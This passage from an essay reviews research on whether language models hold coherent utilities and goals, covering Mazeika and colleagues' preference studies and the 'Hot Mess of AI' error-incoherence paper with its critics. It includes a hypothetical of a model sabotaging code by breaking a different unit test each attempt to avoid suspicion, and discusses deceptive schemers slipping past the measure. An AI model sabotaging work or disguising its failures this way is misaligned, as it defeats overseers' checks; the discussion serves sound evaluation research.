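To test the second claim, Mazeika and colleagues included lotteries among the options, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. They compared the utility fitted to each lottery with the expected utility of its prizes. The two came closer together as models improved, even when a model had to supply the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the expected utility over the individual candidates who might win.

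This is evidence that the better models came closer to expected utility, but its strength depends on how the researchers measured the utilities. They inferred the distances between utilities from how often the model changed its answer, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's method infers them from choices between lotteries. If a model always gave the same answers, the researchers could learn only the order of its preferences. A small average error could also hide a pattern like the Allais choices in a few lotteries.

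The forced choice also makes completeness hard to test, because a model must answer "A" or "B" even if it can't compare the two outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues nevertheless take more decisive answers as a sign of more complete preferences. On some close questions, GPT-4o tended to pick "A" whichever outcome came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". The researchers count such answers as indifference, which improves the fit of the utility functions but doesn't rule out a preferential gap like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. They could look for such a gap by slightly improving one option, as in Thornley's test.

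A common worry about such questionnaires is that the answers depend on the wording. Mazeika and colleagues varied the language, punctuation, phrasing and option labels, and also placed the question after a long passage about software. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini remained highly correlated across the versions. However, the correlation can be high even if many close decisions change, because the list also allows easy comparisons, such as a kayak against an asteroid impact, that will come out the same in almost any wording.

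Indirect questions can also give different results from direct ones. From GPT-4o's choices, the researchers calculated that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They note that the same model may answer no when asked directly whether it values one country's people above another's. The fitted function summarises answers to one kind of question, so it doesn't by itself show that the model uses the same values elsewhere.

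When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers could also predict the fitted utilities from the models' internal activity, more accurately for larger models. This second result goes beyond the as-if reading, although information can be present inside a model without determining its choices.

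Most of the outcomes were single events or states, and a few were activities, such as spending three hours on an infographic about the history of mathematics. None was a complete trajectory. The study therefore can't show how a model would rank different ways of reaching the same outcome, or whether it would do anything to bring about the outcomes it prefers. The newest models tested came out in 2024, and the findings may not apply to models from 2026.

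### Systematic errors and random ones

Arguments about AI risk often imagine a system that fails by competently pursuing the wrong goal. Such a system should make similar mistakes each time, whereas a system with no stable goal might fail differently on every attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure the difference by splitting errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

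Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. The paper now uses "error-incoherence" to mean the share of the error that comes from variance. This share ranges from 0 to 1.

The paper mainly uses a logarithmic measure of error, but found similar patterns with squared error, which is easier to calculate by hand. Give the option the model picks a value of 1 and the others 0, and do the same for the correct option. If a model either answers correctly or picks one particular wrong option, its scores on that question are as follows:

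| How often it is wrong | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1% of the time | 0.0002 | 0.0198 | 0.99 |

Hägele and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family programming tasks, questions about AI safety, and multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question.

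Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer reasoning than the median were still more incoherent than the shorter ones, though about as accurate.

Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose a little with model size, and the trend was noisy. Averaging several attempts reduced incoherence, as expected, but an agent acting in the world often can't do this because it can't undo its first attempt and start again.

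Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. A forum post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that this conclusion relies on the ordinary meaning of "incoherent", which is not what the experiments measure. A very capable system that rarely fails can have a high incoherence score, as the last row of the table illustrates, and a broken one that always gives the same answer scores 0. The post adds that in most of the experiments larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. For example, larger Gemma 3 models were more coherent on four of five groups of questions.

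A reply from the paper's side accepted some of this criticism, agreeing that parts of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment and suggesting "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The paper's later wording, "error-incoherence", reflects that concession. Two other posts make different objections. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that a hypothesis unrelated to the models could explain the results equally well, and *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the paper counts together failures with different causes and remedies.

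The finding about length is better supported than the one about size. In the table, the measure oddly gives a lower score to a model that is wrong more often. That doesn't explain the finding about length, because questions with longer reasoning produced both more errors and higher scores.

A more serious problem for the conclusion about goals is that the measure calculates error against the researchers' target instead of the model's own. Suppose a model is trying to make a program fail and, to avoid suspicion, breaks a different one of its ten unit tests each time. Each attempt passes nine tests, and over many attempts each test fails a tenth of the time. The average squared error per test is 0.1, of which 0.01 is bias² and 0.09 is variance. The model's error-incoherence is therefore 0.9, although it pursues the same goal throughout. The forum critic similarly complains that the paper largely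 assumes away deceptive schemers.

The outcomes here are final answers and test results. Attempts are sorted by their number of steps, but what happens during those steps doesn't affect the error. An agent that cared about how it did a task could therefore look incoherent. So could a POST-agent, which is designed to choose at random between trajectory lengths.

### Measuring pursuit over several steps

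Mazeika and colleagues have a small test of whether models value some things as means to others. Each of 20 scenarios has two starting states and two end states, one good and one bad. For example, the first start might lead to the good end with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.2. If only the ends matter in themselves, with values g and b, the starts should be worth

V₁ = 0.7g + 0.3b and V₂ = 0.2g + 0.8b.

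With g = 10 and b = 0, these are 7 and 2. The researchers fitted g and b to the language model's utilities for all four states, and called the remaining mismatch the instrumentality loss. The loss was lower in more capable models. It stayed high when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely, so fitting g and b doesn't guarantee a low loss.

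This measures goal-directed valuation over two steps, but the language model only compares descriptions of states and never has to take either step. Similarly, a person may value studying because it leads to a degree and still not study.

Hägele and colleagues tested something closer to pursuit by training small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to imitate an optimiser. The optimiser moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical valley,

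f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b),

where b is the lowest point and the matrix A determines the valley's shape. After training, each transformer starts from a new point and repeatedly predicts the next move from wherever its own last move has taken it. Bias measures how far the average position is from b, and variance measures how widely the positions scatter.

Error-incoherence rose during a run for transformers of every size. Larger transformers ended closer to the bottom, but bias fell much faster than variance as size increased. Hägele and colleagues infer that the transformers learn the right objective faster than they learn to carry out a long series of steps towards it. The forum critic replies that the smaller transformers were biased because they lacked ability, and that this is no evidence about systems that can reach the intended goal but prefer another.

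The test measures progress over many steps, which the choices between accounts or pairs of outcomes could not. However, the goal is still an end state, since any route to b would count as success. The researchers also chose that goal and supplied the optimiser to copy, so the runs can't show whether a system that picked up its own goals during training would keep pursuing them, or would find another route if somebody blocked the first.
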